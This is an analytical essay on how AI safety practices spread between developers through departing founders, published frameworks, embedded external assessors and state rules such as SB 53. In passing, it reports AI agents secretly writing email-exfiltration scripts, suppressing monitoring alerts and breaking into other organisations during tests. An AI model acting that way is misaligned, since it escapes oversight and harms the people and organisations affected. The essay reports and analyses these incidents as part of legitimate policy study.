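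Training a model differs from socialising a recruit because one change affects every copy. Hundreds of agents running on the same model therefore don't provide the check that hundreds of colleagues do, any one of whom might independently refuse to join in wrongdoing. Training can also have unintended effects. OpenAI disclosed in November that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone unauthorised, though it never ran them. The company suspects that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

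People still choose the training, set the limits on access and decide when to stop, so their norms still matter in those decisions. But OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company has also warned that people may struggle to monitor or direct research as AI does more of it. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. An employee with 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is false may increasingly have to rely on one model's account of what another has done.

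## How safety practices pass from one AI developer to another

In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations during tests, and both companies responded by pausing some of their training. Companies can come to work alike because people move between them, managers copy what a rival has published, or a government makes the same demand of them all. These resemble the three routes to similarity that DiMaggio and Powell described. Hodgson found that a routine usually needs personal contact as well as written instructions to take hold somewhere new, so people who change companies should spread practices best, although documents are much easier to trace.

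### Founders who left together

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues, including his sister Daniela Amodei, who had overseen safety and policy, and Jack Clark, the policy director. He has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

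In "Disagreements and Intra-Industry Spinoffs" (2010), Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson theorize that employees leave to start a rival when they disagree strongly enough with managers about what the firm should do. If they are right, a spin-off should differ from its parent on the subject of the disagreement and resemble it in most other ways. Anthropic roughly fits this pattern. Its founders kept training ever larger language models, as they had at OpenAI, but set up a different governance structure. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic, with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, was the only one of twelve developers to have a clear oversight body outside its board.

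Damon Phillips (2002) studied what spin-offs inherit, using fifty years of records on Silicon Valley law firms. When a lawyer left to found a new firm, the new firm was more likely to survive and the old one more likely to fail, especially if the founder had held a senior post. Phillips attributed this to the resources and routines that left with the founder. But a senior lawyer also takes clients, so survival is an indirect measure of routines. In a later study (2005), he looked at a practice directly and found that founders from firms where women had held leading positions were more likely to promote women in their own firms. This is closer to a norm passing from parent firm to spin-off, although lawyers who already favoured promoting women may have chosen such firms.

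A spin-off doesn't by itself make an industry more cautious. Suppose that 40 of a developer's 100 staff would object to an early launch, and 15 of the 40 leave to found a rival. Everyone at the new company would object, but the share at the old one falls from 40% to 29%, and the two companies together still have 40 objectors. The founders can write the new company's rules from the first day, which the Silicon Valley study by Baron and colleagues suggests is the easiest time, but their old employer loses some people who would have argued for similar rules.

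Anthropic's founders may have brought the practice of holding a model back with them from OpenAI. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and then released the model in stages until November. Two of those founders, Amodei and Clark, worked on GPT-2. In 2022 Anthropic finished an early version of its chatbot Claude but did not release it until after ChatGPT had appeared, partly because it didn't want to speed up a race. The two decisions are similar, but Anthropic may also have found it easier to wait because a start-up with few customers loses less by doing so. The practice may have survived at OpenAI too, which spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, long after Anthropic's founders had left.

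### Researchers who moved alone

Safety researchers have continued to move from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of his resignation in May 2024, and John Schulman followed in August but stayed only about six months. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the other way round. That figure is suggestive at most, because it comes from an investor's analysis of career data and covers engineers in general, with no record of their views on safety.

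One person who changes companies probably has less effect than a group that leaves together. The cardiologists Molitor studied soon adopted most of the local practice when they moved, so a lone safety researcher may absorb her new company's norm faster than she spreads her old one. Anthropic's founders left together, so when one of them acted in the old way, the others recognised it and knew what to do next, as Nelson and Winter would expect of people who share a routine.

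If Leike brought a practice with him to Anthropic, it should have appeared in the teams he joined soon after he arrived, and later or never in other teams. Outsiders can't check this, because developers don't publish how each team works. It would also be hard to tell his influence from that of existing staff, some of whom had worked with him at OpenAI and presumably had similar habits already.

### How frameworks spread

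Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks too. Stelling and colleagues count twelve that kept the promise and name six that did not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither made the promise nor published a framework. Since the companies had promised this to governments, some were probably responding to political pressure as well as copying one another.

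Outsiders helped spread the idea. METR, then called ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on its first framework and encouraged other developers to write their own. A small organisation that works with several companies can pass a practice between them without anyone changing jobs.

Some details seem to have spread along with the general idea. Naver, a South Korean company, promised tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, a schedule similar to the one in Anthropic's first framework. Anthropic later relaxed its schedule, but the Naver framework that Stelling and colleagues scored still had the three-month interval.

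Companies have been much slower to copy arrangements that give somebody power. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer that adopted the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks on every point would score 75% in risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks. The median developer scored 20%, and no other part of the frameworks had so large a gap. OpenAI's framework had no equivalent of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions on training and release, and Anthropic had no standing committee like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, even though each company had been able to read the other's framework for more than a year.

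Hannan and Freeman's theory explains well why a list of dangerous capabilities passes between developers more easily than the post of an officer who can refuse a launch. The theory treats authority as part of an organisation's core, which is hard to change. A manager can copy the list in an afternoon without anyone losing authority, but if she copies the post, someone at her company loses the final say over launches.

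Imitation can also spread looser rules. Frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came to include clauses that let each company weigh its risks against those its competitors were already taking. Suppose that every developer will accept a launch at most 10% riskier than the riskiest model on the market. After ten launches, each at the limit, the accepted risk is about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1^10), even though every launch followed the rule. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may need to coordinate to prevent this increase.

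OpenAI and Anthropic have also exchanged methods directly. In 2025 each tested the other's models and published its findings. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's view that such tests work better when organisations compare notes, because no single team can explore every way of designing them. Such an exchange can teach testers more than a framework can, because they see how a method performs on a model they know well. However, it doesn't determine how a company responds to a bad result.

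### What a score for risk culture can show

Stelling and colleagues also scored how well the frameworks covered risk culture. Eight of the twelve developers got 10% or less, meaning a bare mention at best. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for describing attention to risk in its staff's daily work, regular safety drills, and interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory information security training. xAI also got 50%, for saying it might survey employees about important future developments in AI.

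The scores for speaking up varied more. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each got 90%, partly because staff could report breaches anonymously. Anthropic also promised not to impose agreements that could stop current or former employees from criticising it publicly over safety. OpenAI got 25%, because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

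These numbers are based on documents, so NVIDIA's 75% does not show that anyone there has taken part in a drill. Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for having a process without judging its quality, so a company could score well for hiring an auditor who lacked the expertise to find problems.

The choice of evidence affects how the companies rank. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also counts other evidence such as published safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' scoring, discloses that it had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

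Scoring text is still useful because it identifies what an employee can appeal to. Tilcsik's study of a government agency suggests that an unused rule can become valuable when people who believe in it arrive. Repeated scoring also shows when a promise gets weaker. Between February and August 2025, for instance, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. To connect the scores with conduct, a researcher would have to visit companies with high and low scores and find out, for example, how many had held a drill in the past year.

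### A pledge that OpenAI matched in a day

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. OpenAI followed the same day, when Sam Altman promised that it would do likewise, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

Both companies already had some experience with outside review. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside groups testing early versions of its models since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers provided their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. Altman's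 promise went further, because employees can look around and ask unplanned questions.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that within a month, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed at the start of October were worried that the company would go back on a recent safety commitment. OpenAI replied that it had not abandoned the commitment. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, later recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked his colleagues why these negotiations were necessary, since Altman had already promised.

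On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of "embedded" assessments.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, who may speak only to staff OpenAI approves |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | A narrower study than METR had proposed |
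| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on unreleased models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can suggest people to speak to, but OpenAI chooses them.

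OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

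The critics are right on the narrow point that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". The lack of standards is a reason to begin with a small trial, but that is not what Altman promised.

The terms look better than what developers had previously put in writing. All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. OpenAI has now agreed not to remove material from Apollo Research's reports simply because it is unfavourable, though it may remove confidential information, including evidence. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under. Transluce will publish what access it asked for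 and what OpenAI refused. It is taking no payment, and its full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The limits on conversation matter most for safety norms. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI has seen a colleague skip a test. If she isn't on the approved list, she can't discuss it with Apollo in any depth without the company knowing. After the dismissals in October, she may well decide to say nothing. Even if she does talk, Apollo can publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, which gives the company some reason to cooperate.

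OpenAI has a legitimate reason for some of these rules. AI companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, CNA reports. But an evaluator who has worked inside several developers could also tell one company's testers about a better method used at another. Rules strict enough to prevent every leak would probably also stop evaluators from sharing most of those lessons.

None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, as thezvi points out. The assessors will mostly study models and tests, and a six-week visit may not coincide with a major launch. Robinson experienced 12 launches in three and a half years at OpenAI. At that rate, the chance of at least one launch in six weeks is about 33% if launches happen at random times. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment, which OpenAI says would include information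 on how test results affect decisions to release a model. That information would come closer to revealing a norm than anything in the first phase.

Even the technical questions may go unanswered. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that researchers at Nightingale think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

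### What governments require inside a company

Governments can spread a practice to companies that would not have copied it on their own. The table lists the main rules and agreements and what each requires of a developer's staff and managers.

| Rule or agreement | Legal force | What it requires inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act | Named responsibility for serious risks, enough resources for the people who manage them, and a healthy risk culture |
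| California's SB 53 | Binding | Follow the published framework, explain changes to it, report serious incidents, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's law | Binding | Undergo an audit |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

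SB 53 makes large developers' written safety promises enforceable by requiring them to publish safety policies and follow them, as Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop* emphasises. A tester whose manager wants to skip a promised step can point out that skipping it may be illegal. But the law also gives lawyers a reason to promise less, since writing "we will run this test" creates a legal risk that writing "we may" avoids. Developers have to explain changes to their policies, which makes weakened promises visible but doesn't forbid them.

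Developers have responded partly by writing more documents. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Both companies kept their older frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues judged Anthropic's older one more comprehensive than its new one. When a company has one policy for regulators and another for its own purposes, Meyer and Rowan's work suggests checking which one its engineers use.

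Auditors could answer that through an audit like the one Illinois requires, if they are allowed to compare the policy with the history of particular launches. If they are only allowed to confirm that the policy exists and that somebody signed the forms, the result could resemble that of Ontario's surgical checklists, which had nearly perfect compliance but led to little change in outcomes.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. No court can enforce it, but OpenAI said that its November assessments supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is weaker than that pledge, because it calls for independent assessments of safety controls, which OpenAI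 can arrange without giving anyone the access of an employee. A company can use a weak public agreement as an excuse to drop a stronger private promise, though the Accord and the pledge together may also have made it harder for OpenAI to do nothing.

Officials have also used ordinary corporate law. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure, according to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that monitors the company. The one the group considers most important requires directors, in decisions about safety and security, to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This changes what directors may consider, whereas most of the AI laws add duties lower in the company. But directors meet in private, and one who also considered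 profits could easily give other reasons for a decision.

Imitation and compulsion have both been shown to spread written rules from one developer to another. But no one has yet shown that either of these routes, or the movement of people between developers, has spread a working norm. The closest case is the use of outside assessors, which has changed who may examine OpenAI's models, but nobody has measured whether staff now think outsiders should examine them.

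The EU code lists anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns as one sign of a healthy risk culture. If every company that signed the code asked the same questions each year, and recorded how long each respondent had worked there and which developer they had worked for before, the EU's AI Office could use the answers to see whether people who change companies bring their expectations with them. The code currently lets each company choose its own questions, so companies can pick ones they expect to do well on.
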